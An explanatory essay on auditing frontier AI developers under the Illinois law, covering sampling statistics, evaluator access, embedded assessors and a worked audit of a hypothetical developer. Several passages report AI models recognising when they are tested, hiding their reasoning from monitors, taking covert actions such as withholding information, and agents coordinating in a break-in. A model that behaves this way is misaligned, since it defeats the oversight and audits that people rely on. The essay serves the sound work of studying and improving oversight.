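AAL-1 is too low for a law about compliance because an auditor at that level can't find gaps between documents and practice. Legislators should explicitly require something close to AAL-2.

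### What a clean sample proves

Auditors rarely have time to read every record. Suppose a framework promises that an employee will review every alarm from the monitoring system within a day, and the system raised 5,000 alarms last year. The auditor picks 25 at random and finds that employees reviewed all 25 within a day.

To see how many of the 5,000 could still be failures, let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance that one random record is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* records are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor looks for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

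(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 25 records, *p* is about 11%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that at most about 11% of the alarms, or some 560, were failures.

| Random records checked, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

Dividing three by the number of clean records gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the failure rate. The estimate is slightly high for small samples and very close for large ones. If one of the 25 records is a failure, the limit rises to about 18%, and the auditor also has to find out what went wrong.

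The formula assumes the sample is a small part of the total. If there were only 40 alarms and 25 chosen at random were clean, the auditor could say with the same confidence that at most two of the remaining 15 were failures. With four models a year, the auditor should check every one instead of sampling.

The calculation is valid only if the auditor, rather than the developer, draws the 25 records and the list they come from is complete. A developer could leave embarrassing alarms off the list, so much of the work in this kind of check goes into comparing the list with another source, such as the monitoring system's own count of alarms.

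Sampling suits routine procedures because there are many similar cases, failures are visible in the record, and a small failure rate is usually tolerable. If staff review 2% of alarms a few hours late, the company should fix the problem, but the delays may not have harmed anyone.

Testing for a rare catastrophic behavior takes many more trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, that result is still compatible with a thousand failures a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials. A developer with enough computing power could run that many, since models work quickly and cheaply compared with people.

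However, more trials help only if they resemble the situations that will arise when the model is in use, and nobody has a complete list of those. The trials must also be independent. The agents that joined the Hugging Face break-in could exchange messages, so it would be a mistake to count each one as an independent trial. People who misuse models also don't choose their requests at random, but keep trying until something works.

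For dangers of this kind, searching for the worst case is better than measuring the average. The auditor has skilled people try to cause the failure, then checks whether the safeguards would stop it. No simple formula converts an unsuccessful search into a failure rate, so the auditor can report only who searched, for how long and with what access.

Test results are also becoming harder to interpret. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models more often solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Good behavior in a test is therefore now weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, although a model that misbehaves in a test still shows that it can misbehave.

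OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut one model's rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. The company warned that the models' growing ability to recognize tests might have affected the results. An auditor could not tell from those two percentages how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work.

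The practical response is to combine tests with records of what models did on real tasks, where they had less reason to suspect they were being tested. Auditors also need to examine models before they are finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research stands to gain from this argument, but the timing of the incident supports it.

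### Giving access without losing secrets

The evidence most useful to an auditor is often what a developer most wants to protect. Developers worry that an evaluator will take their methods to a rival. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information the laboratories treat as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the story as carried by The Indian Express, reports that possible precautions include having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

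On-site access can be safer than remote access. Remote testing often means sending the credentials for a sensitive model over the internet, where an attacker could steal them. On site, the developer can provide its own laptops, an escort and a locked room. Charnock and colleagues point out that other fields already do this. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank and can read its systems but not change them. In patent lawsuits, the other side's experts may inspect source code only on a secured computer, without taking copies, and each inspection is logged. Companies planning a merger keep their most sensitive documents in "clean rooms", which are isolated offices or computer systems.

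Limits on copying can leave the developer in control of the evidence if all the auditor's notes have to stay on the developer's laptop. But the auditor has to be able to defend a conclusion months later, and anyone who checks the auditor's work needs to see the evidence. A sensible compromise is to hold the notes in escrow, with a third party who releases them only under agreed conditions.

Escorts and company laptops also let the developer watch the audit. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which the developer cannot observe the auditor's tests, because a developer that saw the tests could prepare its models for them. A security team might reasonably log which files the auditor opens, but it should keep those logs from the people under audit.

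Software may eventually ease the conflict between access and confidentiality. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system from the nonprofit OpenMined that uses protected areas of a chip to let an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its material private. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials so far involved only small systems not in use.

Redaction is the last safeguard and the easiest to abuse. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive information, leave the evaluator in control of the rest, and have the evaluator say whether the missing parts matter to the conclusions. METR has followed a version of this practice. In a review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged the company's redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. Anthropic, Google,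 Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

A pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026 had weaker terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers were escorted and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so a reader of such a summary can't know whether something important is missing.

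Any agreement should also specify what happens when the developer refuses access. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do, with a fair process for settling disputes. Charnock and colleagues mention an exit clause that would ease developers' fears by letting a company withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to join a voluntary pilot, but in a compulsory audit it would let the company suppress the findings the public most needs.

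### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host such assessors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access".

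According to The Indian Express, on October 5 OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over publication in their negotiations with evaluators, though by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. Lawmakers have begun to address access. The Illinois act has an access clause, the European Union's code of practice includes access terms, and there is a plan in California to study embedding. The arrangements at both companies, however, rest on contracts.

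Anthropic set out its terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying its staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team must also keep its work from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

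Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* mentions no right to delay publication.

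These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is currently in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. So when a developer advertises an "independent evaluation", it's worth asking which terms the evaluator had.

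Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that regulators appoint bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
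- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful actions.
- Transluce, a research laboratory, is spending six weeks on site to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is analyzing training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on the task. Apollo Research's plan is the closest to an audit because it starts from four specific claims, such as that models have not tried to subvert oversight during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends trying to verify or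 disprove the developer's claims in this way, which gives the assessor something definite to accept or reject.

Under Apollo Research's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

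OpenAI's terms also allow for delay. Its September principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, and its November post provides for disclosure periods. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a security hole that someone could exploit, but there's no good reason to hold back a finding that the company skipped a test, because publishing it creates no such danger.

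Critics focused on limits on whom assessors can talk to. Apollo Research's assessors can freely interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, adds that in many cases the company can approve each member of an assessor's team.

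The restriction on conversations is a serious weakness. Employees who know about a problem are less likely to mention it if their employer has to be told first that they want to talk. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, reportedly over how they shared information with outside collaborators, said publicly that the structure makes it easy to hide things. They have a grievance, but their dismissal could also discourage other employees from speaking.

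METR's access at Anthropic resembles assurance level AAL-2 and exceeds it in some respects. It falls short of AAL-3 because METR cannot see the architecture or examine whatever it likes. OpenAI's four projects give deep access to narrow subjects, but together they do not amount to an audit of the company. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor hired to check compliance would need the release records and decision logs for every model, and the freedom to question the people who signed them.

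## Carrying out the yearly audit that Illinois requires

Subsection 10(d) of the Illinois act contains nearly all the rules for the audit. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor access to its records and publish the report. The act leaves many of the harder decisions to the auditor.

This is partly due to late edits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11 would have required the auditor to report "any identified instances of noncompliance". Eight days later, a second amendment instead required the auditor to describe "material deviations" and say whether the developer had "substantially complied". The final act keeps the second amendment's two phrases but defines neither.

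### When the audit starts and what period it covers

The duty to hire an auditor begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that already has a frontier model and first passes $500 million in revenue during 2028 qualifies on January 1, 2029, and its duty begins on April 1. A company that already meets the revenue test qualifies as soon as it starts training a model large enough to count as a frontier model.

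The act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but it doesn't specify the period to audit or set a deadline for finishing. This matters most in the first year, because the audit requirement and the duty to have and follow a framework both begin on January 1, 2028. An auditor who finished that month would have almost no conduct to compare with the framework. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that most of the act's other duties begin a year earlier, but the act doesn't specify whether the first audit should cover 2027.

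A sensible contract would cover all of 2028, schedule several visits and fix a date early in 2029 for the signed report. Without that date, a developer that disliked a draft could delay the report for months by continuing to ask questions about it. Under such contracts, the first reports would become public in spring 2029.

### Which duties the audit covers

The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Its title is "Frontier AI framework", but it contains several other duties. A large developer must:

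- write, publish and follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model;
- send the state emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework;
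- explain its redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years;
- hire the auditor and publish the report, which means that from the second year on, the auditor also checks what the developer did with the previous report.

The audit clause does not cover the 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents (Section 15), the yearly disclosure statement (Section 18) or the whistleblower rules (Section 20).

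Published summaries of the law disagree about what the audit covers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of the "framework requirements". METR, in a guide updated in July 2026, also includes the transparency reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describe an audit of compliance with the whole act, as do Levi and colleagues. Crowell & Moring describe audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which goes beyond the act's text. METR points out that the act does not direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe.

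The wording supports reading the audit as covering all of Section 10 and nothing else. In the same subsection, the Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor unredacted versions of everything published under "this Act", so it used the broader phrase when it meant the whole Act. However, a federal rule can replace the Illinois rules only if it requires audits of incident reporting at least as strict as those "required by this Act", which suggests that somebody involved in the drafting thought the Illinois audit already covered incidents. That is some evidence of intent, but not enough to override the plain words of the audit clause.

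An auditor should name Section 10 in both the contract and the conclusion, and never write that a developer "complied with the Act". Incidents can still come into the audit indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them, and the developer must do what its framework promises. If it promises to investigate every serious alarm within a day, the auditor tests whether it does, even though the state's 72-hour deadline is outside the audit. A public claim that the company had no incidents could also violate the ban on false statements.

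An auditor may find that the developer reported an incident a week late, or that an employee lost their job after complaining. Leaving this out of the report because it falls under another section would mislead readers. The auditor should inform the board in writing, mention the matter in the report as outside the audit's scope, and consider whether it casts doubt on anything within the scope. The developer could also commission a separate check of Sections 15, 18 and 20, with its own conclusion. This would add fairly little to the cost, since the auditor would already be reading the company's records.

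An auditor can't check everything a company says in a year, so checks for compliance with the ban on false statements need a practical limit. The auditor could compare the transparency reports, the framework's web page and senior managers' main public statements on safety with internal records. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Whether a statement meets that test is a legal question, so the auditor should report any mismatch and the facts behind it rather than declare a violation.

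### Setting the rules before the fieldwork

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, this phrase refers to established rules for auditing financial statements. Frontier AI has no equivalent, as the technology trade group TechNet complained during the debate on the bill. NetChoice, another trade group, argued in testimony that the auditing profession could not feasibly meet the requirement by 2028.

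The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that there was enough time and that the law would encourage people to develop the missing standards. It also called the audit relatively modest, because the auditor does not have to judge a model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. This is a good answer for much of the work, because accountants already have general standards for checking non-financial claims. Those standards cover planning, evidence and record-keeping, but not how to tell whether a developer's hacking test was the one its framework described. The first auditors will have to choose a method for such points and explain it.

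The auditor should also define the act's vague terms in writing before looking at any evidence. After a bad finding, a developer has an obvious reason to argue for a generous definition. A planning document might use these two:

- A deviation is material if it would change a reasonable reader's view of how well the company controls catastrophic risk. This always includes giving customers a model before a required test result exists, hiding a known departure, and letting the same control fail repeatedly.
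- A developer has substantially complied if it kept its central promises throughout the year and no material deviation was deliberate, repeated or left uncorrected after the company learned of it.

These definitions have no official status, and another competent auditor might choose stricter ones. Financial auditors often start from a percentage of profit or revenue, but a percentage would be a poor substitute here because a developer that runs 11 of its 12 safety tests on time may have missed the only one that mattered.

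### Turning promises into tests

Northmere, a hypothetical developer, releases four models in 2028 and changes its framework once. Its auditor first checks that the framework covers the ten subjects listed in the act, then looks for the promises it makes on each.

| Subject | Northmere's main promise |
|---|---|
| Standards | Compare the framework with published standards every year |
| Danger thresholds | Before release, test each model for help with biological weapons, hacking and evasion of human control |
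| Safeguards | Switch on listed safeguards when a model reaches a threshold |
| Review before release | Have the head of safety read the results and approve the release |
| Outside assessors | Have an outside laboratory repeat the biological test once a year |
| Updates | Publish and explain each material change within 30 days |
| Security of model weights | Have two employees approve every copy of unreleased weights |
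| Incidents | Open an investigation within 24 hours of a serious alarm |
| Governance | Give the board a safety report every quarter |
| Internal use | Assess a model before more than 100 employees use it |

These are better promises than many real ones, but most still need work before anyone can test them. "Test each model", for example, doesn't specify whether staff must test the exact version that customers receive. The auditor agrees on a precise meaning with Northmere and writes a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. Here are three of them:

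| Testable statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| For all four models, staff finished all three tests, on the version customers received, before the first customer got access | Test logs, customer access logs, digital fingerprints of both versions, interviews with testers |
| Two authorized employees approved each copy of unreleased weights before anyone made it | The storage system's record of copies, matched with approvals; an attempt to copy a harmless file with only one approval |
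| Staff opened an investigation within 24 hours of every serious alarm | The monitoring system's own list of alarms, matched with investigation files; interviews with staff on duty |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor can compare fingerprints to confirm that the model that staff tested is the one Northmere released, without taking a copy of it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest this, among other checks, in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

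The auditor also tests whether each rule works in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax as a warning. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures, but it left known weaknesses unpatched and attackers used them. At Northmere, the auditor tries to copy a file to check whether the storage system enforces the written rule requiring two approvals.

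Before matching any records, the auditor has to establish how many models there were. Northmere lists four, and its billing system and transparency reports also show four. But the company shipped 23 smaller updates during the year. A substantially modified model needs its own transparency report, and the act lets each developer describe in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. The auditor applies Northmere's rule to each of the 23 updates.

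Northmere changed its framework on June 12, so the auditor has to judge the timing of each model's tests by the version in force when Northmere released that model. Before the change, Northmere had promised to finish its tests at least seven days before release. The new version requires only that they finish before release. Northmere published the change on July 5, within the 30-day limit, and explained that the waiting period delayed urgent fixes.

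| Model | Last test finished | Release | Rule in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | February 11 | February 22 | Seven days before release | Met |
| May | May 8 | May 17 | Seven days before release | Met |
| August | August 18 | August 15 | Before release | Three days late |
| November | November 10 | November 14 | Before release | Met |

An auditor who used only the December version of the framework would have applied an easier test to the February and May models. The act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether dropping the waiting period was wise.

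The other duties in Section 10 need less judgment. Each transparency report must contain seven basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and four summaries about the risk assessments, in a format that computers can read. There are only four reports, so the auditor checks everything in them. The auditor also checks when Northmere sent its summaries of internal-use risk to the state. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that assessed nothing could argue that it had nothing to send. Northmere cannot rely on that argument because it promised to assess models before wide internal use.

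### What the auditor may see

The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the act. The act does not specify who decides what is necessary or how to settle disputes. "Materials" plainly includes documents, but the act doesn't mention interviews, live computer systems or the models themselves. An auditor who needs access to these should have it written into the contract.

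It also helps to tie each request to a testable statement and ask whether the auditor could reach a conclusion without the item. Northmere can reasonably refuse to hand over the August model's weights, because a fingerprint is enough to identify the version. It can't reasonably withhold the test logs, which are the only proof of when a test ended. The auditor can establish the date of the biological test without the model's answers, but needs to see at least some of them to confirm that staff ran the test described in the framework. A biologist on the audit team could read a sample in a locked room at Northmere's offices, since the act expressly allows the developer to require on-site review and to restrict note-taking and copying.

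Gomez and colleagues distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires enough suitable evidence to support a firm conclusion, from limited assurance, which an auditor gives after doing less work or seeing less evidence. When a developer denies technical access that the audit needs, they propose that the auditor give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. The Illinois act doesn't specify which kind it requires, so a developer could try to buy the cheaper limited assurance, and only a careful reader of the report would notice.

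### Judging a late assessment

In September, the auditor compares the test logs with the release dates and finds that the August model's hacking test ended three days after customers got access. The auditor learns from interviews and system records that a computer failure stopped the test on August 12 and staff restarted it two days later. The release manager had already ticked the box for completed tests because they were scheduled to end on August 13. Northmere's release software relied on the tick, and the head of safety approved the release after seeing an interim score. The final result was below the danger threshold.

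This delay affects several duties. Northmere broke its promise to test before release, and the head of safety approved the model without the final result. The August 15 transparency report also wrongly stated that all the tests were complete and presented the interim score as the result.

The auditor should reject Northmere's argument that the deviation is not material. Northmere points out that it ran 11 of its 12 tests on time, that the twelfth was only three days late, and that the model turned out to be below the threshold. But the promise is meant to let the company stop a dangerous model before anyone outside can use it, and for three days customers were using a model whose hacking ability Northmere had not finished measuring. Nobody at the company knew on August 15 that the result would be good. The deviation also clearly falls within the definition that the auditor wrote in advance.

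The answer would be different if staff had finished the test on August 13 and filed the paperwork on August 18. The head of safety would have had the result in time, and the late filing would be a minor deviation. The auditor should probably still list it, because the act requires "a description of material deviations" but also "an explanation of any deviation", which could include minor ones. A short appendix would satisfy either reading.

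Deciding whether Northmere "substantially complied" is harder. The better reading of the act is that a developer can substantially comply and still have a material deviation to explain. The act lists substantial compliance and material deviations as separate items, and it requires a description of the deviations "if applicable", whatever the answer on compliance. Levi and colleagues summarize the act as requiring an explanation of each deviation if the developer did not substantially comply, which suggests that a company with a material deviation has failed. Under that reading, one serious mistake would produce the same answer as a year of neglect, and auditors would be under pressure to call serious mistakes immaterial.

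On this reading, Northmere substantially complied, though not by much. The failure happened once, nobody hid it, and the company fixed it after the auditor raised it. In October, Northmere corrected the transparency report and changed the release software to read the test log directly instead of relying on a ticked box. The November release went through the new check. If the release manager had known on August 15 that the test was unfinished, or if the November test had also been late, the auditor should have concluded that Northmere did not substantially comply.

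If the auditor had not begun fieldwork until January 2029, the false transparency report would have stayed uncorrected for about five months, and the developer would have made another release under the same weak control.

The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the August statement was lawful. The exemption requires the statement to have been both reasonable and made in good faith. The release manager seems to have acted in good faith, but ticking a box before the work was finished may not have been reasonable. A finding of substantial compliance doesn't protect Northmere from a penalty, because the penalty clause covers any developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and does not contain the word "substantially".

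### Writing and publishing the report

The report must contain seven things. Northmere's might look like this in outline:

| Required part | Northmere's report |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer substantially complied | Yes, with Section 10, during 2028, with one material deviation |
| Material deviations, their explanation and recommendations | The late hacking test, its causes, and advice to restore a short waiting period before release |
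| Detailed assessment of internal controls | Until October, the release software accepted a tick without proof; the head of safety can stop a release |
| People involved in the audit | Six names, including a biologist and two security specialists |
| Conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them | One auditor used to work at Northmere and took no part in judging former colleagues' work |
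| Method and information reviewed | Standards and definitions used, records matched, people interviewed, material withheld |
| Signature of the lead auditor | Certifies the results |

The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part of the auditor's report. It is the only part that the act requires to be "detailed". The May 11 version also required a detailed assessment of the developer's steps to comply, but legislators replaced that with a simpler description of whether the developer substantially complied. The controls section is therefore the natural place to describe weaknesses that have not yet caused a violation.

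DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act does not define "internal controls". The auditor must assess the "designation and empowerment" of senior staff responsible for "such implementation", but the act does not make clear what is being implemented. DLA Piper takes the phrase to mean implementation of the framework. The ambiguity seems to come from a later edit, since the May 11 draft referred to staff "responsible for ensuring compliance". That earlier wording supports a broader reading that includes the people in charge of transparency reports and the other duties in Section 10.

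To judge empowerment, the auditor needs evidence beyond a job description. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases where the framework stopped or changed a decision, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. Northmere's head of safety delayed the February model by four days over the sales director's objection, which is good evidence of authority. The August approval shows that authority isn't enough when the person holding it receives incomplete information.

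The method section should show readers how far they can rely on the auditor's conclusion. If Northmere refused an interview or withheld records, the section should say so and explain how that affected the conclusion. The auditor should let Northmere check a draft for factual errors and secrets, and should record every resulting change.

The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and to send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. If Northmere receives the report on March 5, 2029, it must publish by April 4. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

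### Preparing through internal audit

A developer that waits until the outside auditor arrives to read its own promises closely is likely to have trouble with the audit. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier AI company could set up an internal audit function, as companies in other industries have done for decades. Their practical advice fits the Illinois audit well, although they published it before the act and wrote it mainly with the European Union's code of practice in mind.

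The internal auditor begins by listing the main risks and tracing how each could lead to harm. This shows which controls are meant to prevent that harm and who is responsible for them. The results go into a yearly plan that the board approves. In the paper's sample plan, a review of the company's hacking tests takes 100 days and a review of its incident response takes 80, so a developer cannot leave all the work until the last quarter of 2027.

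Northmere would benefit most from a register of every promise in the framework. Each entry would name the employee responsible, the control meant to keep the promise, the record that proves the control worked and where staff store that record. Latham & Watkins recommend similar documents, including clear procedures for passing incidents up to senior managers and for changing the framework. Compiling the register also reveals promises that nobody is responsible for, which are much better discovered before the year under audit begins.

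Record-keeping deserves early attention. In one of the paper's sample findings, a company following its standard retention rules had deleted important data before investigators could examine it. If Northmere kept its test logs for only 90 days, the August logs would be gone by the end of November. An outside auditor who arrived in January could not tell when the hacking test ended, and might have to report that the promise was impossible to check.

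Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires an audit. Large developers can practice on the safety frameworks that California has required them to publish and follow since January 2026. Northmere's internal auditors could take a model released in 2027, test the company's promises as an outsider would, and see which records are missing.

One review a year is probably not enough. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three appear between yearly audits. They recommend updating the audit plan during the year and adding short reviews, of six to eight weeks, when something unexpected happens. They also discuss continuous automated checks, which are expensive to build for a whole company, but Northmere needed only one to catch its problem. A program that compared the test log with the release date would have raised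 an alert on August 15, before the error had gone uncorrected for a month.

The company can staff its internal audit with employees, outside specialists or both. Gomez and colleagues think a combination is best, with a chief audit executive inside the company bringing in specialists as needed. Employees know the systems and can see secrets without taking them outside the company, while outsiders add skills and credibility. Staff who helped design a control shouldn't audit it until some time has passed. A firm that helps run the internal audit would also be a poor choice for the Illinois audit, because it would be judging its own work.

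The outside auditor should use the internal reports to decide where to look, but has to retest the important findings. Preparing for the audit can also tempt a developer to tidy up its records. If Northmere's internal auditors had found the late test in August, they should have corrected the public report, kept the original logs and given the outside auditor their findings. Changing the logs or the checklist to make the dates fit would have turned an honest mistake into deliberate deception.

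## Writing the certificate: what it should attest and what it cannot

Few people will read the whole audit report on Northmere, the invented developer whose August model reached customers three days before its hacking test ended. Customers, journalists and legislators will want a single page showing whether the company passed. A certificate of compliance can be that page, but no state requires one for frontier AI. Existing laws and bills do require signatures, with meanings that differ.

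### What people already have to sign

In Illinois, the lead auditor signs the report, "certifying the results of the audit". The signature covers all the results, so damning reports carry it as well as clean ones. The clause is almost identical to one in SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required, each year, an audit report signed by the lead auditor and a statement of compliance for the attorney general signed by the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior. The officer would have had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had read and any outsiders they had relied on. They would also have had to assess the risk that following the company's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent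 a catastrophe. That assessment is an unusual and useful part of a compliance statement because it makes the company acknowledge that it could follow its protocol and still not be safe.

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 required the officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and the developer to give reasonable assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Amendments in August 2024 removed the perjury penalty and replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. The amended standard is easier to certify honestly, because an officer can know what care the company took but can hardly predict how a new technology will turn out.

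SB 1047 would have required the auditor to list every identified instance of noncompliance. Illinois legislators later replaced that wording with "material deviations". They also left the officer's statement out of the audit section, so nobody at the developer has to sign a claim for the auditor to check.

California's AB 1405 requires a different kind of signature. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit "was conducted in accordance with the requirements of this chapter". This statement covers the auditor's conduct, so an auditor could truthfully sign it at the end of a report that lists a dozen failures by the developer. The 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, had each auditor certify only that the audit "was completed". The final wording is better, but a developer could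 still mislead people by advertising a "signed audit statement under California law".

### What belongs on the page

The auditor should identify the company by its legal name, which can differ from its brand name. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to hire an outside auditor every year. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), a report on one of these audits, lists the audited service as X and the audited provider as Twitter International Unlimited Company, of Dublin.

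The certificate must also list the models it covers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-controlled product and readers assume the rest are controlled equally well. A developer may also have research models, previews for business partners and versions adapted for one customer. Northmere's auditor should list the four releases of 2028 by date.

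The certificate should next state the criteria and their version. Northmere had two versions of its framework in 2028 because it dropped its seven-day waiting period on June 12. If the certificate stated only that Northmere "complied with its framework", a reader who looked up the current version would think the company had never promised to wait.

The auditor should give the first and last day of the audit period. European rules require each period to begin immediately after the previous one ends. Without such a rule, a developer could leave two months unaudited and release its riskiest model then. Illinois has no such rule, so readers have to compare the dates on successive certificates to find any gaps.

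The level of assurance indicates how thorough the auditor was, either in accountants' terms or on the AAL-1 to AAL-4 scale. The Illinois act doesn't require the auditor to state this level.

The auditor should also list important evidence they did not see. AB 1405 requires this, including any "material gaps" in evidence or access and anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess. Illinois requires only the method and "the nature of the information reviewed". If a report lists only the 14 interviews that took place, readers can't tell that the developer refused a fifteenth.

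The certificate itself should list any material deviations, with their dates and any repairs, because people will share it without the report. The conclusion should be one sentence, using terms the auditor has publicly defined.

A named person should sign the certificate on behalf of a named firm. AB 1405 counts partnerships and corporations as auditors, so it seems to let a firm sign without naming anyone, while Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing that found better results when lead auditors had to sign their findings. The certificate should also name the firm because it keeps the records and will still exist if the lead auditor leaves.

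The end date is the hardest element. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to specify the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change. They point out that aviation already works somewhat like this, since a company must apply to amend its certificate if it changes enough to stop meeting the requirements. But AI developers change their products far more often, and nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

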